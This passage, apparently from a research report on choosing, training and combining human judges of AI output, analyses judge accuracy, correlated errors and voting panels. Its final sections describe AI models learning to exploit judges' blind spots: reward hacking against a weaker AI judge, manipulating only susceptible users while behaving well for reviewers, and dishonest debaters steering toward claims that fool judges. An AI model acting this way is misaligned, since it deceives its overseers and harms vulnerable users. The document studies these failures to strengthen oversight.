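| 4 | H | H | M | H | H | H |
| 5 | H | H | H | M | H | H |
| 6 | H | H | H | H | M | H |
| 7 | M | M | H | H | M | M |
| 8 | M | M | H | H | H | H |

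A simplified version of the algorithm gives each judge a single accuracy and assumes that both kinds of output are equally common.

1. Treat the majority verdicts as provisional answers.
2. Score the judges against them. Grace and Hugo each match 7 of the 8, Lena matches 6, and Iris and Karl match 5 each.
3. Turn each accuracy *p* into a weight, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and count the votes again. Grace and Hugo get 1.95 each, Lena 1.10, and Iris and Karl 0.51 each. On output 8, "manipulative" now has a total weight of 3.89 and "honest" has 2.12. The difference of 1.77 corresponds to an 85% probability that the output is manipulative, so the majority loses.
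4. Score the judges again using the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle. Grace and Hugo end up near 100%, Lena near 63%, and Iris and Karl near 50%.

Eight outputs are far too few for reliable estimates, but the calculation is the same for thousands. The full algorithm also estimates how common each kind of output is and how often each judge is right about each kind. Those accuracy estimates give each judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate, from which a developer can calculate d′ and the criterion.

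Estimating the two rates separately can help. In one simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), three judges labelled each item and were worse at recognising one of the two categories. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which estimates the rates separately, recovered 88% of the right answers, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

### When most judges make the same mistake

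The votes in the table could also have a different explanation. Output 8 may be honest, and Grace and Hugo may both have misjudged it because they share a suspicion of polished writing. The algorithm would still favor their votes, because it uses only who agrees with whom.

This becomes a serious problem when a manipulative tactic fools most of the judges. Suppose 30 of 100 outputs contain fake statistics that fool four judges every time, while a fifth judge, Vera, always detects them. On the other 70 outputs, each of the five judges is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

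| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four fooled judges | 63% | about 93% |
| Vera | 93% | about 63% |

The other four judges outvote Vera on all 30 outputs, which lowers her estimated accuracy and therefore her weight. Further rounds of the algorithm only reinforce these estimates. A developer who used them to choose judges would drop the only one who resists the tactic.

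*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) uses an algorithm that assumes each judge behaves the same way throughout, and that judges' mistakes are independent of one another for a given right answer. Both assumptions fail here because fake statistics make all four judges worse on particular outputs at the same time.

A later method called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, also estimates how difficult each item is. It puts the probability that judge *m* labels item *i* correctly at

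$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_m \beta_i}}$$

where α is the judge's ability and β is higher for easier items. But if two judges both have positive ability, this formula puts them on the same side of 50% on any given item. It therefore can't describe a tactic that usually fools one of them and rarely fools the other.

Hidden test items are a better remedy. Ten planted outputs with fake statistics would reveal the difference between Vera and the others immediately.

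### Weighting judges instead of excluding them

Weighting judges by accuracy wastes less information than using a cut-off, which excludes a judge just below it and counts one just above it as equal to the best. When judges' mistakes are independent, the best weight for a judge with accuracy *p* is again ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a judge with 62% accuracy gets 0.49, one with 57% gets 0.28 and one with 52% gets 0.08.

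Weighting judges by reliability matters most when some judges do worse than chance. These judges get negative weights, so their votes count for the opposite answer. The simulations with product names originally included two hostile judges among twelve. Without them, weighting improved on a majority vote by less than 0.01 percentage points.

Weights based on short tests need correcting for luck. In the earlier example, the best estimate of true accuracy for someone who scored 80% on the 20-item test was about 61%, which gives a weight of 0.45. Using the uncorrected 80% would give a weight of 1.39, about three times as high.

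The cost of having several judges label each comparison is another obstacle. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one judge, so the Dawid–Skene algorithm would have had little overlap between judges from which to estimate their accuracy. A developer in this position can still give a better judge's comparisons more influence on the reward model, but needs hidden test items to find out who the better judges are.

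### How much selection gains

Suppose judges' true accuracies again average 57% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a developer hires the tenth of candidates who score highest on a screening test. On tasks like those in the test, the earlier formula for the gain in accuracy becomes

$$1.75 \times \sqrt{R} \times 5$$

percentage points, where *R* is the reliability of the test.

| Items in the test | Reliability | Average score of those hired | Their average true accuracy | Gain | Testing time per person hired |
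|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 78% | 60.6% | 3.6 points | 10 hours |
| 100 | 0.51 | 69% | 63.2% | 6.2 points | 50 hours |
| 390 | 0.80 | 67% | 64.8% | 7.8 points | 195 hours |

The people hired after the 20-item test scored 21 points above average, but most of that was luck. The test's reliability is only 0.17, so they keep 17% of their lead on new items. Their lead shrinks even if nobody's ability changes, because good luck doesn't carry over. A longer test selects better judges, although their scores on it are closer to average.

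The last column is based on three minutes per item and ten candidates for each person hired. If the judge hired gives 1,000 verdicts, which is 50 hours of work, the longest test takes almost four times as long as the work. For a judge who gives 10,000 verdicts, it adds about 39% to the hours worked. Giving everyone a short test, then giving only the better half a long one, would cut testing time by nearly half but lose a few of the best candidates.

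A gain of 7.8 percentage points could matter a good deal in training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if 57% of judges prefer the right answer, the reward model scores it 0.28 higher than the wrong one, and if 64.8% do, the difference is 0.61. The gain will be smaller on new subjects or against new tactics, to the extent that judges' ability doesn't carry over.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best precedent for this kind of selection is in forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence research agency IARPA held a tournament in which teams gave probabilities for geopolitical events months to a year ahead. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the team gathered thousands of volunteers online and combined their answers to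 hundreds of questions.

After the first year, the project moved the best 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. On one set of questions, a forecaster who gave every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.53. The best superforecaster in the second year scored 0.14, more than 60% better than the control group.

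This lead was not mostly luck. AI Impacts reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If luck alone had put people in the top 2%, only about 2% would have stayed there.

Selection was only part of what helped the superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they did not show the expected regression toward the mean two years in a row. Selection alone can't prevent regression, so something else must have offset it. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", and point to motivation, task-specific skills and a better environment as well as cognitive ability.

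The elite teams were probably a large part of that environment. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, having to give evidence for their answers helped team members avoid errors, and people in elite teams shared more news and asked each other more questions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the project's lead over the simple average of the crowd to training against cognitive biases, teams and prediction markets, selecting the best people, and better algorithms for combining forecasts. The full lead therefore overstates what selection alone could achieve.

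The project provides another reason to test judges on the task itself instead of relying on credentials. In Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015), Michael Story says that an amateur with a good forecasting record will generally beat an expert without one.

The comparison with judging AI has several weaknesses besides the fact that forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. RLHF rewards a model for exploiting its judges' mistakes, whereas world events don't adapt to exploit forecasters' mistakes. Forecasters could also research a question and revise their answer, while a judge may have three minutes. The project also needed only a small group of top forecasters. Hiring the top 2% of judges instead of the top 10% would raise the 390-item test's gain to about 10.8 points, but would require testing 50 candidates per hire.

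### Whose values the judges represent

Selecting judges can narrow the range of people who influence a model. OpenAI acknowledged that InstructGPT's judges did not represent everyone the model would affect. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and almost 90% had a university degree.

Even a fair test of accuracy could make this worse. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 2 points in average accuracy, and the standard deviation within each is 5 points. If a developer uses a perfectly reliable test and hires the top tenth of the combined groups, about two-thirds of those hired will come from the higher-scoring group. The gap may not reflect general ability, since it can depend on which items the test includes, as it may have in the headline experiments.

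Coyne proposes separating the questions and giving each to suitable people. A developer should choose judges who know about medicines to check whether a model has given the right dose, because that is a question of fact. Whether a word is offensive depends on what a community thinks, so judging that requires a representative sample. On political controversies, Coyne thinks a representative group should have real authority over the model's behaviour. Removing people from that group for disagreeing with the developer would defeat its purpose.

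This is a good answer for checking quotations or calculations, but manipulation is harder to assign to one group. It is a matter of fact whether the sleep-supplement answer left out two trials, but whether the omission was misleading depends partly on what readers are entitled to expect. A representative group can also be manipulated. The users who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o liked it, and a larger, more representative sample might have liked it too. One remedy is to have selected judges mark misleading claims and flattery before the representative group votes, though this gives the selected judges some influence over the vote.

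Another option is to hire the top tenth of each group separately. In the example with two groups, this would restore equal numbers and lower average accuracy by only about 0.2 points, but it may not be legal everywhere. OpenAI said it could not hire contractors on demographic criteria, so it asked candidates for the InstructGPT work which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise.

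## Training judges

Selecting judges excludes most candidates and doesn't improve those who are chosen. Training could help everyone, and it seems to have helped the Good Judgment Project's forecasters. But a course on manipulation may make people quicker to suspect it without making them better at telling it from honest argument. Any improvement may also wear off.

### Courses in catching liars

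*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch et al., 2016) combined 30 experiments that compared trained people with untrained ones, 3,614 people in all. The trained people scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on average. The tests had about 20 statements each, and on a test of that length chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so the gain is roughly 4 points, enough to raise a typical judge's accuracy from 54% to 58%.

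| What people learned | Experiments | Gain in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in the content of a statement | 7 | 0.65 | 0.47 to 0.84 |
| A mixture of methods | 9 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Signs in body language or voice | 10 | 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Only whether each verdict was right | 4 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 |

The signs in the content were mostly signs of truth. People describing something they really experienced tend to give more detail, correct themselves and admit forgetting things. The small gain from feedback depends on a single experiment, and falls to 0.06 without that experiment. Hauch and colleagues suggest that feedback helped so little because people learned whether they were right but not which signs they had missed.

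Greater suspicion can't explain the overall gain. Untrained judges are biased towards belief, but removing that bias completely would raise their accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on a test that is half lies, because they would catch more lies but wrongly reject almost as many truths. In the 11 experiments that scored lies and truths separately, training raised accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and left accuracy on truths almost unchanged, whereas greater suspicion alone would have lowered it. If a typical judge goes from catching 47% of lies to 55%, and still wrongly suspects 39% of truths, d′ doubles from 0.20 to 0.40.

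Training also changed the criterion. Courses on the signs of lying improved accuracy only on lies, while courses on the signs of truth improved it mostly on truths. Hauch and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people learned useless signs. Those who learned supposed signs of lying called more statements lies, and those who learned supposed signs of truth called more statements true.

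The average gain is probably somewhat inflated, since it was 0.37 in published experiments and 0.20 in unpublished ones. Courses of 20 minutes or less had no effect, and neither did lectures or videos without written instructions, though these comparisons are based on few experiments. It is unclear whether the gains last, and Hauch and colleagues recommend retesting people after various delays.

Commercial-style training in reading very brief facial expressions looks unpromising. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to take such a course, a bogus course or no course. Those who took the real course were no better at detecting lies. However, with only five videos per person, the experiment could have missed a gain of several points.

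Studying content worked best, which is encouraging for judges of AI output. But the specific signs are unlikely to carry over to AI, because they come from the way human memory works.

### Games that teach manipulation

A different approach is psychological inoculation, named by analogy with vaccines. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes it as warning people that someone may try to mislead them and showing them in advance what is wrong with the attempt. Inoculation can target a particular false claim or a general technique, such as emotional manipulation. People judging an AI would need something close to the second kind, since nobody can list a future model's false claims in advance.

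The best-known example is Bad News, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player acts as a fake news producer and must gain followers without losing credibility, using six techniques that include impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and discrediting opponents.

In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) had 196 people rate 18 fake headlines before and after playing either the game Bad News or an unrelated game. Bad News players became better at spotting manipulation techniques and more confident in their judgments. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) reported that the game also protected people against real manipulative posts that had gone viral.

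A test with only fake headlines can't show whether people have become better at judging headlines or just more suspicious of them. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) therefore reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, for which ratings of true headlines were also available. It measured how well participants told true headlines from fake ones by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing.

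In the 2020 experiment, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.73 to 0.75 among Bad News players and from 0.70 to 0.71 in the comparison group, and neither change was statistically significant. But the Bad News players became much more likely to call any headline false. Across all the studies, discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played the games and 0.09 among those who did not, a difference of 0.08 that could easily be due to chance.

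Four research teams then independently repeated the 2020 experiment with more true tweets. In all four, Bad News reduced belief in true tweets about as much as in false ones.

### The inoculation researchers' replies

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, applied the critics' method to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and short videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall.

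This reply is serious, but weaker than the number of experiments suggests. Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the experiments all came from one extended research group, so they may share a flaw. For example, if the group's fake headlines had unrealistically obvious signs of being fake, people could learn to spot those signs and gain little protection outside the experiments. He notes that a separate team, Hoes and colleagues, collected its own data and found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

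The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The figures that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham report imply a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.4 around their difference of 0.08, so their analysis doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The evidence suggests that the games make many people more suspicious and may also improve their judgment a little.

Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that the games improve discrimination more when players also do exercises with feedback. Some of these researchers helped develop the games, so this result too needs independent replication.

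Judges who have just learned about manipulative jargon could start rejecting correct legal arguments because they contain legal terms. A reward model trained on their judgments would then learn to penalize jargon instead of manipulation.

### Five minutes of training on AI faces

Gray and colleagues, who found that super-recognisers did no better than guessing at spotting AI-made faces, also tested a training course of about five minutes. It pointed out common errors in generated faces, such as odd teeth and hairlines, and included a few practice faces with immediate feedback. Super-recognisers who took the course caught 64% of the AI faces, compared with 41% for those who did not. People with typical face recognition caught 51% with the course and 31% without it.

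Sensitivity also improved, by about the same amount in both groups, so the super-recognisers kept their lead. If this holds for other tasks, developers should not treat training as a substitute for selection, because trained ordinary judges would still do worse than trained exceptional ones.

The course worked much faster than most lie-detection training, probably because a misshapen tooth is a clear sign once someone knows to look for it. But participants took the test right after the course, on faces from the same generator, so the result is little evidence of how long the benefit lasts or whether it extends to other generators.

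### Answers afterwards and warnings beforehand

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, compared learning from past answers with getting help on the current item. They used conversations from Golden Balls, a British TV show in which two contestants each secretly choose to split or steal a prize averaging over £13,000. If only one steals, that person takes everything. Nearly all contestants say they will split, but 46% steal.

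In the first experiment, 615 people each watched 20 conversations and estimated how likely one of the contestants was to steal. They were right 53.5% of the time. The 159 who learned the contestant's real choice after every guess were no more accurate than the rest.

An algorithm using the size of the prize and contestants' age, words, voices and expressions predicted their choices correctly 65.6% of the time, so there were patterns to learn. But it had trained on 302 contestants whose choices it was given. Twenty answers may be too few for a person to discover the same patterns, particularly when nobody explains which cues revealed a contestant's choice.

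In the second experiment, the algorithm flagged four of the 20 videos as showing someone very likely to steal or very likely to split. Three of the four flags were correct. Some people saw each flag before the video, some saw it afterwards, and some saw no flags.

On the flagged videos, the area under the curve was 0.54 without flags, 0.66 when the flags came before the video, and 0.58 when they came after it. The improvement from 0.54 to 0.58 was not statistically significant. Many people who saw the flags after the video said they relied on their own opinion.

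The flags helped only while they were on the screen, and taught people nothing they could use elsewhere. People who saw flags first did slightly better on unflagged videos too, but they were already ahead before the first flag appeared, and they did not improve as they saw more flags.

Showing flags first also makes people's judgments less independent. People judged about 64% of the flagged videos correctly with the flags and 52% without them, but they would have scored 75% by following every flag. A developer who shows flags to judges is therefore partly collecting the flagging system's judgments, including its mistakes. To measure the judges' own ability, the developer would have to test the same people without flags.

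### A training programme for judges

None of this research trained people to judge manipulative AI arguments, but it suggests how a developer could start. Practice items should include right and wrong answers, each argued both honestly and manipulatively, like the four versions of the question about the captain and his ship. If nearly all the practice items are manipulative, judges can succeed by rejecting everything and will learn to do so.

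Immediately after each verdict, the judge should see the right answer and an explanation of it. For the sleep-supplement answer, it would be better to show the two missing trials and explain how a judge could have found them than to just say "manipulative". It would also be sensible to give judges written guidance they can reread, since lectures alone performed so badly.

Judges also need practice in estimating their own accuracy. People in the first Golden Balls experiment thought on average that they had been right 56% of the time, which was close to the truth. But individuals' estimates did not correlate with their own accuracy, so the group looked well calibrated even though its members could not tell how good they were.

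In a calibration exercise, judges state their confidence in each verdict and later see how often they were right at each level. This takes many verdicts, because someone who says "90% sure" and is right 7 times out of 10 may have been unlucky. A perfectly calibrated judge would do that badly about 7% of the time. Someone who says "90% sure" and is right 70 times out of 100 is overconfident and should say 70%. The exercise makes verdicts easier to weight but does not improve sensitivity. A course that raises confidence without raising skill, as Bad News may do for some players, makes calibration worse.

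Judges will probably need refreshers, though there is little evidence on how often. In one experiment that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, Bad News players were still more cautious 13 weeks later, but they had taken several tests in between, which may have acted as reminders. In another experiment, without those extra tests, the effect was gone after nine weeks. Both results concern caution, so it is still unknown how quickly a gain in skill fades.

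### Showing that the training worked

A developer should randomly assign some judges to the course and give the others an unrelated task of the same length. Both groups would then judge new items right away and again some weeks later. Comparing judges only with their own earlier scores is not enough, because the later items may be easier. In a test of the game Go Viral!, both the people who played it and those who played Tetris instead were better at judging headlines a week later.

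Swapping the order of the test items also helps show whether training works. Iyengar and colleagues found that Indian participants distinguished true headlines from fake ones better after playing Bad News, but everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) repeated the experiment with 150 people, half of whom saw the sets in the opposite order, and this time participants did not get significantly better at telling true headlines from fake ones.

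Such a test takes less judging time than ranking individuals. Suppose 100 trained and 100 untrained judges assess 100 pairs each, and true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points within each group. The measured difference between the groups would typically be off by about one point, so a gain of 4 points would be clear. At three minutes per pair, the test takes 1,000 hours, and it doesn't need to be repeated for people who take the course later.

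If an hour's course raised accuracy by 4 points, as lie-detection training roughly does, it would be an efficient use of time. In the earlier calculation, selecting the top tenth of candidates with a 20-item test gains about as much but takes ten hours of testing for every person hired. Candidates could also take the course first and then be selected on their scores afterward. The case for training depends on whether the gain carries over to AI arguments and persists with the next model.

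### Learning the marks of one model

Trained judges may learn what one model's manipulative answers look like instead of what makes them manipulative. Suppose 60% of a model's manipulative answers contain a stock phrase, and only 20% of its honest answers do. Judges who flag every answer with the phrase have a d′ of 1.10, the same as Nadia and Tom, even if they understand nothing about the arguments.

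In the next model, the phrase might appear in 20% of both manipulative and honest answers, and the same judges would then have a d′ of 0. If it appeared in 20% of manipulative answers and 40% of honest ones, their d′ would be −0.59, which is worse than guessing. Hedging, which marked the deceptive copy in *RogueAI*, could change in this way.

Expert 3 had excellent scores on earlier models but failed on a later one. More practice on a model judges already know would not help with this problem, and a test on new items from that model would not reveal it. Training should therefore use several models, and the final test should include one the judges have not seen.

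Before a new model arrives, developers could also test for this weakness by having a second system rewrite some test items in a different style while keeping the facts, the argument and the manipulative tactic. Judges who notice that an answer leaves out unfavourable trials should do about as well as before, while those who relied on a stock phrase will do worse.

When the new model arrives, a short test can show which judges need a refresher. On 50 items, chance typically moves a judge's score by up to 7 points, so a fall as large as Expert 3's would clearly not be due to chance. The refresher should explain what the judge missed in those items. A new list of the phrases the model uses most often would be quicker to write, but it would go out of date when the model is replaced.

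## Panels of judges and models that learn their weaknesses

A developer could show each output to several ordinary judges and accept the majority verdict, instead of finding or training better judges. This can work about as well as careful selection if the judges make different mistakes. But voting doesn't correct mistakes that the judges share, and a model trained on their verdicts can learn to exploit those mistakes.

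### More judges or better judges

Suppose five judges are each right 57% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

$$10(0.57^3)(0.43^2) + 5(0.57^4)(0.43) + 0.57^5 \approx 0.63$$

That is better than one judge hired with the 20-item screening test in the earlier example (60.6%), but not quite as good as one hired with the 390-item test (64.8%). Seven ordinary judges would match the 64.8%.

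Which option takes fewer hours depends on the number of outputs to assess. At three minutes per verdict, five judges need 250 hours to assess 1,000 outputs. One judge needs 50 hours, but finding that judge with the long test takes another 195, so the totals are almost the same. For 100 outputs, the panel needs 25 hours and the selected judge 200. For 10,000 outputs, the panel needs 2,500 hours and the selected judge 695. Selection therefore takes less time for large training datasets. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues list limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision, and a panel of five uses up both five times as fast as one judge.

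A developer can also do both. Five judges who had all passed the long test would reach 76% by majority vote if their mistakes were independent.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Now suppose half of the outputs contain a tactic that works on most people. Judges classify 84% of the other outputs correctly but only 30% of these, which still averages 57%. A majority of five judges correctly classifies 97% of the outputs without the tactic but only 16% of those with it, which also averages 57%. The panel costs five times as much as one judge and is no more accurate. Adding more judges makes it slightly less accurate, because the majority becomes more likely to be wrong about the outputs that contain the tactic.

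Statisticians describe shared mistakes with a correlation, ρ, between the errors of two judges. It is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they always make the same ones. For *n* judges with accuracy *p*, the variance of the share of correct votes is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

If judges' errors are independent, the variance of the share of judges who err shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. If each judge errs with probability *p* and any two judges' errors have a positive correlation ρ, the variance never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)ρ. A panel of *n* such judges has the same variance as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, and this effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

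To turn the correlation into an accuracy, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a model in which every item has its own chance of misleading a judge. They tested it on juries made by asking one AI system the same question several times, and its predictions were within two percentage points of the juries' real accuracy. For five judges who are right 57% of the time, the same model gives these results:

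| Correlation between errors | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 63.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 61.0% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 58.8% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 57.2% |

A correlation of 0.1 is enough to bring the panel down to roughly the level of one judge chosen with the 20-item test. But the correlation doesn't fully determine how much a panel gains. It was also about 0.3 in the example with the tactic, where the panel gained nothing.

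There is little direct evidence of how strongly people's errors correlate when they judge AI output. In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, the planted tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 points on average, which by itself implies a correlation of only about 0.03, though other differences between the debates would add to this. Research on human liars suggests a correlation of roughly 0.2, because differences between messages explained 21% of the variance in whether a judgment was correct. Most of this correlation came from people's shared tendency to believe what they hear. If judges recognise 61% of truths and 47% of lies, a majority of five will recognise about 70% of truths but only 44% of lies, which makes the panel more accurate overall than one person but worse at catching liars.

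The correlations are much higher for AI judges. Yang and colleagues measured 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. Going from one vote to five with one of the weaker models raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels that mixed models from different companies also did less well than they would have if the models' errors were independent. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports that panels of small AI models added just 0.06 percentage points once single judges were right about 89% of the time. A developer therefore cannot expect a cheaper panel of AI systems to provide the same benefit as a panel of people.

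### Choosing judges who err differently

A panel should therefore combine judges who are good at detecting different kinds of manipulation. Suppose half of the outputs contain jargon and half contain fake statistics. One kind of judge correctly assesses 84% of the outputs with jargon and 30% of those with fake statistics, and a second kind has these accuracies reversed. Every judge is then right 57% of the time overall. A majority vote among five judges of the same kind is also right 57% of the time, but with three of one kind and two of the other, it is right 65% of the time.

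A developer who hires the five top scorers could end up with people who all make the same mistakes. It would be better to look at which items each candidate gets wrong and choose people whose errors differ. This requires a test in which many judges see the same items. In the experiment with 400 judges proposed earlier, about 100 people would read each version of an argument, so researchers could measure shared errors directly.

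Training and standard instructions may make a panel's judgments less diverse. Liu and colleagues suggest giving debate judges a checklist covering evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments, and cite courtroom research in which such aids made different judges' decisions more alike. This is good if the decisions become alike because they are more accurate, but judges who all follow the same checklist may also overlook whatever it leaves out.

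### Groups of people judging AI debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available test of panels. In the study, 507 participants judged claims about ten developments in science and technology. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and gave up. Participants chose an answer, either read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single AI consultant, and then chose again.

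Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again. Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. This is fairly good evidence that the debate helped, because random switching would have occurred at about the same rate in both groups. But with 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

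With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. People switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, so they seem to have followed the consultant whether it was right or wrong. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Chance could explain the difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy, so the difference in how people switched is the stronger result.

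To study voting, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three after the experiments. The members of each group had read the same debate but had not voted together. In a simple majority vote, 43.1% of the groups were right before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

The weighting adds up the confidence ratings on each side. If two people choose the wrong answer with a confidence of 40 each and a third chooses the right one with 90, the third person's answer wins by 90 to 80. This helps if confident people are right more often. After debates, about 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. In consultancy, however, a fluent, unopposed AI system made people more confident but no more accurate, so weighting by confidence could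 give the most weight to the people it had misled most.

The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% compares the same groups before and after a debate, so it doesn't measure how much better a group is than one person. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups' members, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 63% by majority vote, close to what the groups achieved. But with 72 groups the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the result is also compatible with no benefit from voting. The advantage of weighted over simple voting comes from just two groups.

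The groups also showed signs of shared error. Before the experiment, Carro and colleagues asked people about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Under weighted voting, 86% of the groups in which most members started with the correct general belief were right after the debate, compared with 44% of the groups in which most started with a mistaken one.

In another experiment, discussion did not improve accuracy. Participants discussed the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion can spread a good argument, but it also makes people's verdicts less independent.

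Carro and colleagues tested diversity only with AI judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of single-model panels fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the single-model panels, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. The mixed panels combined different models with different invented personalities, so it is unclear which helped. The results are also weak evidence about people, who already differ from each other far more than copies of one model do.

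Because each participant judged only one debate, the study cannot identify good judges or measure how often two particular people make the same mistakes. It had to use stated confidence in place of a track record. If each person judged several debates, researchers could find out whether a confident person is usually right or just always confident, and could compare a panel of ordinary people with a panel of the best judges.

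### When a model trains on the judges' verdicts

The discussion so far has assumed that a model's tactics don't depend on who judges them. The most serious objection to superjudges is that training a model on their verdicts can change its tactics. Suppose each judge in an excellent group sees through one misleading tactic 90% of the time and another 40% of the time. In a screening test where nine in ten misleading answers use the first tactic, each judge catches 85% of them. If the developer then trains a model on these judges' verdicts, the second tactic earns more reward and becomes more common. Once nine in ten misleading answers use it, the same judges each catch only 45%.

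A panel does even worse. If the judges' mistakes on each tactic are independent, a majority of five catches 92% of the misleading answers before training and 38% afterwards. Voting improves detection of the tactics that judges usually catch and worsens detection of those they usually miss, and training moves the model towards the tactics they miss.

Researchers call this *judge hacking*. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which human judges accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, was an early example, though flaws in its set-up make the size of the effect uncertain. Liu and colleagues add little here because they told their AI debaters which tactics to use and did not study whether the debaters would learn them through training.

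A clearer demonstration uses an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging whether each solution was right. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to track accuracy. During training, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. The model received the average of eight separate verdicts on each solution, so it effectively faced a panel of eight identical judges. Averaging reduced random noise but left the judge's systematic errors in place.

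When Kenton and colleagues made the judge even weaker, the model learned to exploit it sooner. Better human judges might therefore delay the problem, which would help if the developer can stop training in time. But nobody can tell when accuracy peaks without knowing the correct answers.

The AI judge in that experiment never changed, but people can notice when a trick is repeated. This helps less than it might seem in ordinary RLHF, because what they notice cannot affect the reward model until the developer collects more verdicts.

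A model may also manipulate some people and not others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only about 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate those users and behaved well with the rest. If this also happens with real people, expert judges could review a model for weeks and see nothing wrong. To detect the manipulation, their conversations would need to look like those of ordinary users, including vulnerable ones.

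The danger is greatest where the model can influence which question the judge decides. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines this in recursive debate, where two AI systems keep narrowing their disagreement to a smaller claim and the judge rules only on the last one. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk. The relevant measure is the judge's accuracy on the worst claim a debater can reach, not on an average claim.

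Diversity among judges is much more valuable against an opponent who looks for their errors than in an ordinary vote. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge is wrong about 2% of claims, and a dishonest debater knows the judge's weaknesses and can steer towards any of 50 claims. There is a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 will fool the judge. If five judges are each wrong about 2% of claims, independently of one another, the chance that at least one claim fools a majority of them is about 0.4%. If all five have the same weaknesses, it is still 64%. Carro and colleagues did not test this benefit of diversity, because their debaters had to defend assigned claims.

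Judges may also face AI systems that are more skilled at persuasion than anyone they have argued with. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion is not necessarily manipulation, but someone who can resist skilled human persuaders may not be able to resist an AI system. Tests for superjudges should therefore use arguments written by strong models.

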